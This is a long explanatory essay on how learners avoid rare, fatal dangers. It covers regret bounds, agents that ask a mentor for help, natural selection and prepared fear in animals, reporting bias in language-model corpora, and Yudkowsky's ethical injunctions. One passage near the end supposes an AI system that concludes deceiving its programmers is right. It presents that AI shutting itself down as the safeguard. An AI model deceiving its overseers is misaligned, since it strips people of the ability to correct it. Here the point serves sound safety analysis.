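A learner could avoid the hot stove effect by occasionally retrying options that look bad, as many learning algorithms do. Researchers measure how well a learner performs while it is still learning by its regret, which is the total reward of some reference policy minus the learner's own. These algorithms typically come with a mathematical guarantee that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps, total regret would then be at most about 1,000, or 0.001 per step.

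This guarantee allows 1,000 mistakes that each lose 1 unit of reward. That is fine if no mistake causes a larger loss and the learner can always continue as before, but it provides no protection if one mistake is fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, a learner that guesses has an expected regret of T/2 over T steps. Its expected regret per step stays at one half however long it runs, because it gets information about the choice only after making it.

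Most performance guarantees for learning algorithms avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some require that the learner be reset to its starting point from time to time, and others require that it be able to get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach compares the learner with the best policy only from the states the learner has reached. By that standard, a learner trapped where all its remaining actions are equally bad performs perfectly, even if its own mistake trapped it there. Other researchers give the learner a safe policy in advance, or tell it exactly which actions are catastrophic.

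### Asking a mentor

Another solution is to let the learner ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that at each step either acts or asks a mentor to show it what to do in that situation. Each step's reward is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, but the agent never sees these rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers. The product of the rewards is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

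They require this total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as T increases, because a tiny risk on each step can still destroy most agents over a long run.

Plaut and colleagues' first theorem shows that if the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking fraction of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so it almost certainly meets catastrophe while the mentor almost certainly doesn't. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in any other.

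Suppose an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks the mentor for help 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent can only guess in them, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. If each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, which the construction allows, the agent can expect about 11 catastrophes. Its chance of avoiding them all is roughly 1 in 75,000, whereas the mentor is certain to avoid them.

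The second theorem is a positive result for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn online if no mistake were catastrophic. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Another is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated. Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero.

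The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen a different action, which keeps the number of mistakes small. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor took the same action in a sufficiently similar earlier situation, and asks the mentor if not. This check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

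Asking also removes the minimum of about 30,000 exposures that a learner needed in the running case. An agent that meets the rare situation S for the first time only has to notice that S is unfamiliar and ask one question.

The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn high rewards, since an agent can be safe and achieve nothing. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can, even when actions have permanent effects and the number of possible states is infinite. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows its own policy, so acting as well as possible in Hell does not make up for ending up there. The proof relies on the agent never seeing the risks. Because the agent cannot tell which departures from the mentor's policy are dangerous, an algorithm that is safe for every possible pattern of risk has to follow the mentor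 closely enough to earn nearly the same rewards.

Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy in 2019, assumed finitely many states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. But Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

These results show what is possible in the long run, but the guaranteed bounds shrink very slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the 2024 bound on how often the agent asks for help takes about 4 trillion times as many steps, and halving the 2025 bound takes about 4 million times as many. An actual agent might need much less help than these upper bounds allow, but neither theorem shows that it would.

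### The bias behind the guarantee

Plaut and colleagues describe their agent as starting with no prior knowledge of its environment. But it does have a strong inductive bias. It knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's, and it relies on an assumption they call local generalization. If x and x′ are two situations, then using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

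L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. Without this assumption, they prove that the task is impossible even when the class of policies has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated.

The assumption is reasonable for many dangers. In the 2025 paper's example, two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption might fail for an agent that compared spots by width alone. The authors reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to tell how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about, not the description itself.

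But whoever supplies that measure of distance has to know, or have learned, that 3 mm matters. A poisonous mushroom that looks almost identical to an edible one poses the same problem. An agent that judges mushrooms by general appearance will find the poisonous one familiar and eat it without asking for help. Asking for help therefore works best when dangers look unusual, and the agent still needs a bias towards the right features to avoid those that look ordinary.

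The mentor also needs the right knowledge. Regret measures only how much worse the agent does than its mentor, so an agent with no regret can still die of whatever would have killed the mentor. A living mentor has never experienced a fatal event either, so any caution about one must come from other people's deaths or from fears inherited from ancestors who survived.

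## How natural selection builds in what one life cannot teach

Inherited fears don't depend on anyone remembering the harm. Those killed by a danger can't learn from it, but their deaths change which genes the next generation carries.

### Selection as a learner that pools lives

Suppose again that the harm in the running case is death, so 26 per cent of those who keep taking the action die of it. In a population of 10,000, selection acts on about 2,600 deaths per generation, and anyone born with a tendency to avoid the action escapes this risk.

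If an individual that dies loses all its offspring, and each benefit is worth 1/100,000 as much as that loss, as in the running case, the benefits of a whole life add 3 per cent to the number of offspring. Those who take the action leave on average 0.74 × 1.03, or about 0.76, times as many offspring as those who avoid it. If each child takes after one parent, the tendency to avoid the action spreads from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 34 generations.

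This calculation assumes that those who die do so before having children. If the deaths were spread evenly over the reproductive years, the change would take more than twice as long. If they occurred only in old age, there would be hardly any selection. In general, avoidance spreads whenever it leads to more offspring, which amounts to applying the decision threshold with gains and losses measured in offspring.

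Pooling works well here because the deaths are scattered and some occur in every generation. It is harder for selection to build in protection against a disaster that strikes everyone at once. Suppose a flood kills half of all unprotected people every 400 generations, and an inherited habit that protects against it reduces the number of offspring by 1 per cent in each generation. Between floods, the ratio of people with the habit to people without it falls by a factor of about 56, and the flood then only doubles it. For the habit to last, the reduction would have to be less than about 0.17 per cent. A disaster that kills cautious and reckless people at the same rate exerts no selection for caution, however often it happens.

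### The smallest danger that selection can detect

Selection has its own sample-size problem. Some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, so the frequency of a gene wanders from one generation to the next even if the gene does nothing. Geneticists call this random drift. Its strength depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances for all, that would drift as fast as the real one. If a gene raises the number of offspring by a fraction s, that advantage has little influence on the gene's fate unless s is well above

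1 / (2Nₑ).

Geneticists often put the long-term Nₑ of humans at about 10,000, which makes this limit 1 in 20,000. A danger that kills 1 person in 10,000 per lifetime gives a protective gene an advantage of at most 1 in 10,000, only twice the limit.

The reason is much the same as for a learner who counts events. When half the copies of a gene are the protective version, and one copy gives half the protection of two, selection raises that version's share by about 0.00125 percentage points per generation. Drift typically moves it up or down by 0.35 points, about 280 times as far. The effect of selection grows in proportion to the number of generations, and that of drift only with the square root of that number, so selection would catch up after about 80,000 generations. But drift alone would usually eliminate one of the two versions long before then, after about 28,000 generations on average.

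A new mutation is even less likely to spread, because it begins as a single copy. One that protects against this danger has about a 1 in 8,600 chance of eventually spreading to everyone, compared with 1 in 20,000 for a mutation that has no effect. In the fatal running case, a protective mutation's chance is about 1 in 4.

Even so, selection can act on much smaller risks than an individual can learn from experience. With 3,000 exposures in a life, a death rate of 1 in 10,000 lives is a risk of 1 in 30 million per exposure, which is 3,000 times smaller than the risk in the running case. In larger populations, selection can act on even smaller risks. Fruit flies have an effective population size of perhaps a million, so their limit is about 1 death in 2 million lives.

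A population can also adapt to only a limited number of dangers at once. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 that replacing one version of a gene with another typically requires selective deaths totaling about 30 times the population. If a tenth of each generation dies this way, the population can make one replacement every 300 generations. Later geneticists showed that fewer deaths can be enough when the same deaths remove several bad genes together, so Haldane's figure is a rough guide.

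### Dangers that change between generations

A danger also has to last long enough for selection to act on it. Cars kill roughly 1 in 100 Americans and have been common for about four generations. Even if every victim had died before having children, the ratio of people with an inherited caution about cars to people without it would have risen by only about 4 per cent in that time.

An animal can learn about things that change too fast for inheritance. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises the behavioural ecologist David Stephens's conclusion that selection favours learning when conditions change between generations but are regular within one. A fixed response works just as well if conditions never change, and it avoids the drawbacks of learning. If conditions change too quickly within a life, what an animal has learned soon stops being useful.

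Aimee Dunlap, who worked with Stephens, turned this into a comparison between how often the same action is best from generation to generation and how reliably experience points to the best action. Suppose one of two fruits is the safer one in 70 per cent of generations. An animal that always prefers that fruit will be right 70 per cent of the time. The animal should follow its first taste if that identifies the safer fruit 90 per cent of the time, but ignore it if it is right only 60 per cent of the time. For her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), she varied both quantities for fruit flies over 30 generations and found that their interaction determined whether learning evolved.

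Selection on learning can work quickly. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, gave flies a choice of surfaces for laying eggs, one containing quinine, a bitter chemical. They designed the experiment so that flies that still avoided that surface hours after the quinine was gone would leave more offspring. The flies' avoidance had clearly improved by about the fifteenth of the experiment's 51 generations.

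### Learning some things more readily than others

In prepared learning, which falls between a fixed response and fully flexible learning, an animal picks up certain associations more easily than others. The usual explanation is that those associations held in its ancestors' world. This explanation is hard to test by comparing living species. As Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, such comparisons rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable.

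Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, got round this by controlling the evolutionary history themselves. They paired quinine with a colour or an odour, and varied the reliability of each pairing in every combination across populations of fruit flies. After 40 generations, the flies' learning matched their history. Where odour had reliably predicted quinine and colour had not, the flies had become better at learning about odour and worse at learning about colour. Dunlap told her university, UMSL (2014), that they had also produced populations with the opposite bias, so the result doesn't just reflect flies having a better sense of smell than sight.

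The flies met quinine in every generation, and it didn't kill them. So the experiment shows that selection can tune learning to the reliability of a cue, but not that it can do so when most individuals never encounter the danger. Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's research group, reports that the evolved populations died out when the pandemic closed the laboratory, so these flies can't be tested further.

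The classic evidence for prepared learning comes from a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. They let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at each lick. They then made some of the rats ill, with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others an electric shock. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, and the rats that had been shocked did the reverse. The first group can't have avoided the flavour simply because it was more noticeable, since the shocked rats ignored it.

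With a bias like this, an animal needs fewer observations to work out which of several possible causes to blame. Suppose that in the lives of a rat's ancestors, 99 in 100 such illnesses came from food and 1 from something that made a noise. A rat that inherits those odds can blame the flavour after a single illness. Without them, it has to wait until it meets the flavour without the noise, or the noise without the flavour, and if the flavour belongs to a poison, tasting it again could kill the rat.

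Garcia and Koelling's rats were adults, so they might have learned from earlier meals that stomach trouble goes with taste. But in 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, which associated illness with taste and shock with the texture of the floor. Some such biases concern finding food rather than avoiding danger. *Origins of Knowledge*, a 2015 review of what animals know at birth, describes birds that, after finding food in one place, learn more readily to try a different place than to return to the same one.

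### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Snakes are a closer example of the problem of rare dangers, because a monkey may not survive its first bite. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1989) worked with rhesus monkeys that had been raised in a laboratory and did not fear snakes. They showed them videotapes of terrified monkeys, edited so that the same terror appeared to be a reaction to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, artificial flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 sessions, the monkeys that had seen the snake or crocodile tapes feared those toys, but the monkeys that had seen the flower or rabbit tapes did not fear flowers or rabbits.

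The monkeys learned differently about snakes and flowers only when there was something to fear. In a follow-up the next year, Cook and Mineka used the pictures as signals for food, and the monkeys learned about flowers as fast as about snakes. This suggests that flowers were not harder for them to notice or remember.

These monkeys inherited a readiness to become afraid, and they became afraid when they saw other monkeys' fear. This suits a danger that varies from place to place, because a monkey on an island without snakes would never learn to fear them. It also depends on other monkeys that already fear snakes. In *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, a 2016 simulation, agents without any preparedness evolved to learn both from their parents and by watching others when their environment was dangerous and changeable.

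Some animals avoid certain dangers without having to learn. In the 1970s Susan Smith hand-raised turquoise-browed motmots, which eat small snakes, so that they had never seen a snake. They pecked freely at wooden rods with green and blue rings, and at rods with red and yellow stripes running lengthwise, but avoided rods with red and yellow rings. Coral snakes have this ringed pattern, and their bite can kill a bird the first time it makes a mistake. Innate avoidance protects birds that would otherwise die before they could learn, and they lose little by it because they can eat other snakes.

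### The case against innate fear in people

Evidence for prepared fear in people is weaker. Most of it comes from experiments in which researchers show volunteers pictures of snakes, spiders and neutral things, give a mild shock after some of the pictures, and measure how much the volunteers' skin sweats. According to preparedness theory, which the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed in the early 1970s, a fear of snakes should fade more slowly than other fears once the shocks stop. Fredrik Åhs and colleagues (2018) reviewed about thirty such experiments, most of which did not show this slower fading.

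A student looking at a photograph of a snake knows that it cannot bite, so these experiments are not a demanding test of the theory that people are prepared to fear snakes. But they were also the main laboratory evidence for the theory, and the same limitation applies to the ones that found an effect. It would be inconsistent to count the positive results as support while dismissing the negative ones.

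Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph (2019) went further and argued that babies have no innate fear of snakes, spiders, heights or strangers. Babies notice snakes quickly but don't usually seem frightened of them, and young children often go up to a live snake in a tank with interest. LoBue and Adolph think researchers have been too ready to call any attention or avoidance "fear".

Heights are their clearest case. Babies who have just begun to crawl often go straight over the edge of a drop, and an experimenter has to catch them. After some weeks of crawling they stop at the edge, usually without showing distress. When the same babies start to walk, they step over the edge again and have to relearn to stop, which should not happen if they had inherited a fear of heights.

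Babies can learn about heights from experience because small falls are common and do little harm. Adolph's team found that toddlers at play fell an average of 17 times an hour. Bad falls are rare, but they follow the same physics as minor ones, so babies get plenty of evidence about them without ever having one. Because children can learn this safely, there is little selection pressure for the knowledge to be innate.

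Children get no such practice with snakes, because there are no minor snake bites to learn from. LoBue and Adolph's evidence makes it unlikely that babies are born afraid of snakes, but they may be born ready to learn the fear from a frightened adult, as Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned it from other monkeys. Babies' quick attention to snakes could help them learn this fear, but it could also help them learn about snakes without any special readiness for fear. Experiments so far don't show which explanation is right.

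### How much a genome can hold

Whatever selection has favoured must pass from parent to child through the genome, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) pointed out that the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Stating which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is a little over 100 billion. A full list of connections would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times as many as the genome contains.

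A roundworm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could list all its wiring in about 63,000 bits. A human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain and can only hold rules for growing it. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argues that such rules still give animals much of what they can do, and that learning adds less than machine-learning researchers tend to assume.

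The main obstacle to building in a rule about a rare danger is probably stating it in terms that a brain can use before it has any experience. Genome size matters less, because picking one rule out of a million takes only 20 bits. A band of red next to a band of yellow activates cells in the eye in much the same way in every motmot, so genes can connect that pattern to avoidance. There is no such fixed pattern for "a driver who has been drinking", because each brain forms that concept for itself.

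In 2024 Zador and colleagues tested the bottleneck on artificial networks. They trained a large network, then used a much smaller one, standing in for the genome, to generate its weights. This could shorten the large network's description by several orders of magnitude, and the resulting network still performed nearly as well as the fully trained original before any learning of its own. On complex problems, though not simple ones, the compressed version was also better at learning new tasks, perhaps because only the generally useful parts of the wiring survived the compression.

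### Evolving a readiness to learn

A genome can also change how an animal learns without specifying what it learns. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) treats differences in how fast animals learn, and how long they remember, as different settings of the same mechanism. One setting might control how much a single illness increases an animal's avoidance of a taste. A gene that raised this setting would produce animals similar to Garcia and Koelling's rats without encoding any particular poison.

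Learning can help selection find an answer that it would otherwise miss, a possibility called the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in 1987 with simulated organisms that had 20 connections, each either right or wrong, and got a benefit only if all 20 were right. Just 1 in about a million combinations works, so selection alone has almost no differences in fitness to act on. But some organisms inherited certain connections as blanks, which they could set by trial and error during life. An organism with ten right connections and ten blanks has to search only 1,024 combinations, and one with eleven right connections and nine blanks has to search 512, so selection can favor each additional right connection. Trial and error can't teach an organism to avoid a fatal danger, however, because an organism that tries the wrong setting dies.

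Selection can improve learning only once learning brings some benefit. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, a 2024 simulation study, found that time spent learning could shrink to nothing in the early generations, when the random networks got no benefit from it. The simulation therefore fixed the number of learning episodes at 20 for the first 10,000 generations before letting it evolve.

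In a more recent simulation, each network inherits starting weights, trains briefly on a task, and gets a score for how well it does after training. The best networks then pass on copies of their original weights, with random changes, but none of what they learned. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving platform, networks evolved this way for 2,000 generations kept the pole up, without training, for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than random networks. Yet they pushed left or right in agreement with successful networks more often than chance would explain.

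The second task was to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. Random networks needed about 1,600 passes through the data, while networks with 4,000 generations of selection behind them needed 148. The selection itself used 40 million passes, since each generation had 100 networks making 100 passes each. It would save more passes than it used only after about 28,000 networks had inherited the result, which is a lot for an engineer but very few for a species.

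The simulation is limited evidence about rare dangers. The evolved networks learned faster on the same facts that had determined their ancestors' scores, and they might not have been faster on new ones. Every network also encountered all the facts in every generation. A closer test would include a fact that most networks never encounter and that ruins the score of those that do, and measure whether later generations learn it from fewer examples.

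### Ethical inhibitions and the odds of being caught

Selection might also have corrected for rare losses in people's dealings with one another. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, asked why people feel they must not steal even when nobody is watching. He allowed that this feeling might have evolved only because groups punish thieves. But he suspected that by the time ethical feelings evolved, people were already clever enough to predict punishment and avoid it. If so, an extra feeling that held them back even when they expected to get away with stealing would seem to waste good opportunities.

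His tentative answer was that people underestimate the odds of being caught because they can't think of every way the truth might come out, such as someone watching from behind the trees. Even if such surprises were rare, the harm from them could outweigh the gains from theft if a thief who was caught lost his standing in the tribe or his life.

Suppose a thief gains 1 unit from each theft but loses 1,000 if discovered, so stealing is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 1 in 1,000. He estimates that chance at 1 in 5,000 and expects to gain 0.8 per theft. If the true chance is 1 in 200, he loses an average of 4 per theft. Yet after 30 thefts he still has an 86 per cent chance of never having been caught, so he will probably conclude that his estimate was right. An ancestor who felt unable to steal would have done better than one who calculated the odds this way.

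The economist Robin Hanson objected that selection could have corrected the estimate itself, which he thought much simpler than adding a system of ethical feelings. In the example, multiplying the thief's estimate by 25 would be enough. This would even be better than an inhibition, because the thief could still take things when it really was safe.

Yudkowsky called this a fair point but doubted that mutations can easily encode knowledge. He noted that people fear snakes rather than holding an abstract belief that snakes are more dangerous than they would otherwise estimate. When the brain raises an estimate, it does so through an emotion. If selection has to produce a feeling anyway, it may more easily produce a feeling that one shouldn't do something than a feeling that one's estimate is too low.

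This reply is plausible for snakes, which look much the same to everyone, but less convincing for theft. An inhibition against breaking the tribe's rules has to attach to rules that each child learns, so it faces the same difficulty as a correction to a learned estimate. Yudkowsky's position gets better support from the case of a thief who has not thought of the watcher behind the trees. The thief gives that risk a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by 25 leaves it at zero. Hanson's correction would have to set a minimum probability of discovery, say 1 in 200, instead of multiplying the estimate. For thefts with these stakes, such a minimum would always forbid stealing, and it would be hard to distinguish from an inhibition.

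The two accounts have different implications for someone who is sure that discovery is impossible. The reluctance should disappear if selection only raised the estimate and the person's certainty overcame that, but it should remain if selection produced a separate inhibition. Readers who replied to Yudkowsky reported different experiences. One felt much less inhibited when he was certain of escaping punishment, and another didn't recognise the feeling at all. These few reports are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that everybody has the feeling.

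Another reader proposed that the inhibition comes from upbringing, and that people inherit a readiness to internalize their parents' serious warnings, which keeps them from eating poisonous berries as well as from stealing. Without the warnings, the reader argued, the inhibition would vanish. Yudkowsky answered that he had already said the rules vary from tribe to tribe. The remaining disagreement is whether selection produced a feeling specific to ethics or a general willingness to obey. The second explanation is simpler and covers more, since children must learn about many dangers from their parents and only some of them are moral.

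The conjecture's main premise also has little support. Yudkowsky offered no measurements showing that people underestimate their chances of being caught, and he acknowledged that his theory might not need them to. Early humans may have been bad at thinking about consequences, in which case an instinct to obey the rules would have helped them whatever they believed about the odds. Honesty could also have helped directly, by making a person more attractive as a partner or ally. All of these accounts predict an inhibition, so its existence is not much evidence for any one of them.

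In a sequel, *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people should follow rules against some kinds of action even when their own calculation favours an exception, because such actions occasionally go badly wrong for reasons they didn't consider. He applied the same reasoning to an AI system whose goals are unfinished. If it ever concludes that deceiving its programmers is right, a mistake in its goals is the likelier explanation, and it should shut itself down without recalculating. A designer would build in this inhibition before the system had any experience of the disaster, as natural selection may have done in people. Yudkowsky said he did not yet know the mathematics needed to make such a rule survive in a system that can rewrite its own code.

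## What a training corpus holds that a lifetime does not

People who inherit a fear don't inherit the reason for it. Parents and neighbours can explain the reason, and once somebody writes it down, it can reach people who never met anyone harmed by the danger and end up in a language model's training corpus.

### Words in a childhood and tokens in a corpus

Children hear or read between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child gets. By age 12, that comes to 24 to 84 million words, which the organisers round up to 100 million.

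Developers measure training corpora in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion training tokens for the language model Beam. If all were English prose, they would make about 18 trillion words, or 179,000 childhoods of 100 million words each.

That overstates how much human experience the model reads about, because training goes through some text more than once and over a third of the tokens are computer code. The same conversion gives smaller numbers for the parts that matter more here:

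| Part of Beam's corpus | Tokens | Childhoods of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| All training text, including repeats | 23.8 trillion | 179,000 |
| The pool of distinct text | 13.7 trillion | 103,000 |
| Web pages in that pool | 7.2 trillion | 54,000 |

Other developers report larger totals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) cites 36 trillion for Qwen3. According to the same paper, the makers of the newer Qwen3.8 haven't disclosed a figure. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, but these include images, audio and video, which can't be converted into a word count.

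Some of the text is synthetic, meaning that software, typically another language model, produced it. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. Synthetic text can describe a known accident in new words, which may help a network learn about it, but it adds no new accidents to the record.

The conversion is rough in other ways too. Developers split text into tokens differently, and *Motif 3* (2026) estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other schemes it compared. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) says that researchers haven't settled what a realistic corpus for a child would contain, and that infants encounter their input only once, whereas recent editions of the BabyLM competition let a model go through its text ten times. Childhood is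 also only part of a life. At 7 million words a year, a person would take in 560 million words by age 80, and Beam's web pages would amount to fewer than 10,000 lifetimes.

### Pooling a thousand lives

These ratios compare amounts of text, not the number of people behind it. Someone might contribute a single forum post about the day a ladder slipped, so a corpus can draw on many millions of people while containing only a small part of each life. The parts people choose to write about are often those in which something went wrong.

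In the running case, a thousand lives contain 3 million exposures and about 300 harms, which fall on about 260 people. If people write the harms down, a learner with all of these records could estimate the risk with a relative error of about 6 per cent, compared with 180 per cent for a learner with records from only one life.

A reader can learn that the danger exists even if few of the harms are written down. If only 1 harm in 100 leads to a written account, the thousand lives still produce three accounts on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. If the harm is fatal, someone other than the victim has to write the account; otherwise the only records left are those of survivors, who never suffered the harm.

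The accounts would be easy to miss in a smaller body of text. If each of the 260 people wrote 200 words about what happened, the accounts would total 52,000 words, about one hundred-millionth of Beam's web pages. A random sample with as many words as a person encounters in childhood would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of including one of them. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) found in *LongTail-Swap* that models trained on small corpora, of 10 or 100 million words, did much worse on rare words than on common ones.

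### How writing distorts frequency

People seldom write that they climbed a ladder and nothing happened, so a corpus is a poor guide to how probable a danger is. If writers report harms r times as often as safe exposures, then a learner that simply counts reports will find

odds of harm in the text = r × true odds of harm.

If r is 100, a harm that happens once in 10,000 exposures appears in about 1 report in 100. In the running case, the learner would think the action loses nearly 1,000 per exposure when it actually loses 9. It would still choose correctly, because the action is worth avoiding at either probability.

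The same distortion leads to a mistake when the action is safer. At a true risk of 1 in a million, the action is worth taking, but the risk estimated from the reports is about 1 in 10,000. A learner that avoided the action would give up 0.9 per exposure, or 2,700 over a life. The opposite mistake can happen when a harm appears only weeks after the exposure. Victims may not connect the two, so writers may be less likely to report a harmful exposure than a safe one. With an r of 1/20, a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 200,000, and the learner would take an action that it should avoid.

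Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named this problem reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They were concerned with programs that gather general knowledge by counting how often text mentions something. In a large collection of phrases from the web, they found "murdered" about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000 times. "Was late" was about 70 times as common as "was punctual". Writers leave out what they expect readers to assume, so they may rarely state the most ordinary facts.

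Coverage varies enormously from one danger to another, so a learner can't correct for it by dividing by a single r, and it may rank dangers wrongly if it makes no correction. In the 1970s, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide deaths as on deaths from disease.

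The research publisher Our World in Data found a similar pattern in *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), which compared American deaths in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Among the causes of death it examined, heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 per cent of deaths but 7 per cent of coverage. On average, a death from one of the other causes got about 17 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease or cancer.

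People's own estimates of risk are distorted in much the same direction. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked volunteers about 41 causes of death. About 80 per cent thought accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes killed nearly twice as many. Most also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. The volunteers generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones.

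News coverage plausibly explains the mistakes about particular causes, such as tornadoes, but it less clearly explains the general pattern. People who are unsure of a set of numbers tend to guess towards the middle, so they overestimate the small ones and underestimate the large ones even if their information is unbiased.

Language models can do better than a simple count of reports because they generalise. A model may infer from text about eyes that people blink often, even though writers rarely mention it. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested this in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). Models such as BERT and GPT-2 were better than counts at judging common things that people seldom mention, but they also overestimated very rare things, sometimes amplifying the bias in their training text. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the result is limited evidence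 about today's systems. Still, a larger corpus written with the same habits has the same bias, because more text reduces random error without changing which events people choose to report.

The best remedy for reporting bias in a corpus is a published rate. A sentence giving the national injury rate per car trip summarises far more exposures than any collection of crash stories. A model that learns this rate and relies on it when asked about the risk can avoid the bias. But many dangers have no published rate because nobody counts the exposures. A poison centre can count the people who call after eating wild mushrooms, but usually not those who eat them and don't call.

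Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on a large set of questions about real events with known answers, using rewards based on proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best average score when it states its true estimate. In the company's tests, a version of Inkling scored 61.1 on the ForecastBench benchmark without searching the web, while five rival models scored between 54.6 and 61.7.

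Such training provides little pressure to get very small probabilities right. The Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasting q when the true probability is p adds (q − p)² to the average penalty. Forecasting 60 per cent instead of 50 therefore adds 0.01, while forecasting 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001. Forecasting 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, a mistake that reverses the decision in the running case, adds about 0.00000001. A model could have an excellent Brier score and still be wrong about every risk of this size.

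### Action, pain and motives

A person can act and see what follows, but a learner that only reads accident reports can't. Accounts of deaths often mention hospitals, for example, so a learner that knew nothing else might conclude that hospitals are deadly. Someone who could send some patients to hospital and keep similar patients at home could test this. A corpus contains the results of many such experiments, but a learner that only reads can't run a new one to settle a question the corpus leaves open.

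The body also provides evidence that people seldom write about. Toddlers' small falls, for example, teach them about edges and balance. Pain arrives with the injury and is usually worse when the injury is worse, so it helps them learn what did the harm and how much the harm matters. A model may learn from text that death is bad, but in pretraining it gets no larger penalty for a wrong prediction about which mushroom is deadly than for an equally improbable prediction about the date of a battle.

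Finally, people have evolved motives. A frightened child backs away without first deciding that survival is worth the effort. A model could compute the correct probability of harm and the correct decision threshold and still not act on them, so its designers have to train it to act.

Later stages of training supply some of what text lacks. *K2-Horizon* describes a stage in which its largest model acts in an environment such as a sandbox (an isolated computer system), a search engine or a simulated user. A program scores the result, and training favours the behaviour that succeeded. The model's actions here have consequences, but a rare disaster may still take tens of thousands of attempts to appear, and the scoring program must then identify it as one.

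A model's lack of first-hand experience may matter less for rare dangers than for ordinary skills. People learn plenty about small falls and burns first-hand, but usually nothing about the harm in the running example. The model's lack of built-in motives seems more serious, because such motives protect people from dangers they have never experienced.

### Learners who have other people

A child's 100 million words include other people's warnings and stories, which the comparison so far has ignored. A fairer comparison has a solitary learner, a learner within a culture, and a corpus. Suppose the learner within a culture lives in a village and hears about every harm that befalls 100 people over their lifetimes, and the corpus draws on a million lives. The rule of three then gives the rarest danger that each record is likely to include.

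| Learner's record | Exposures covered | Rarest danger with a 95 per cent chance of appearing |
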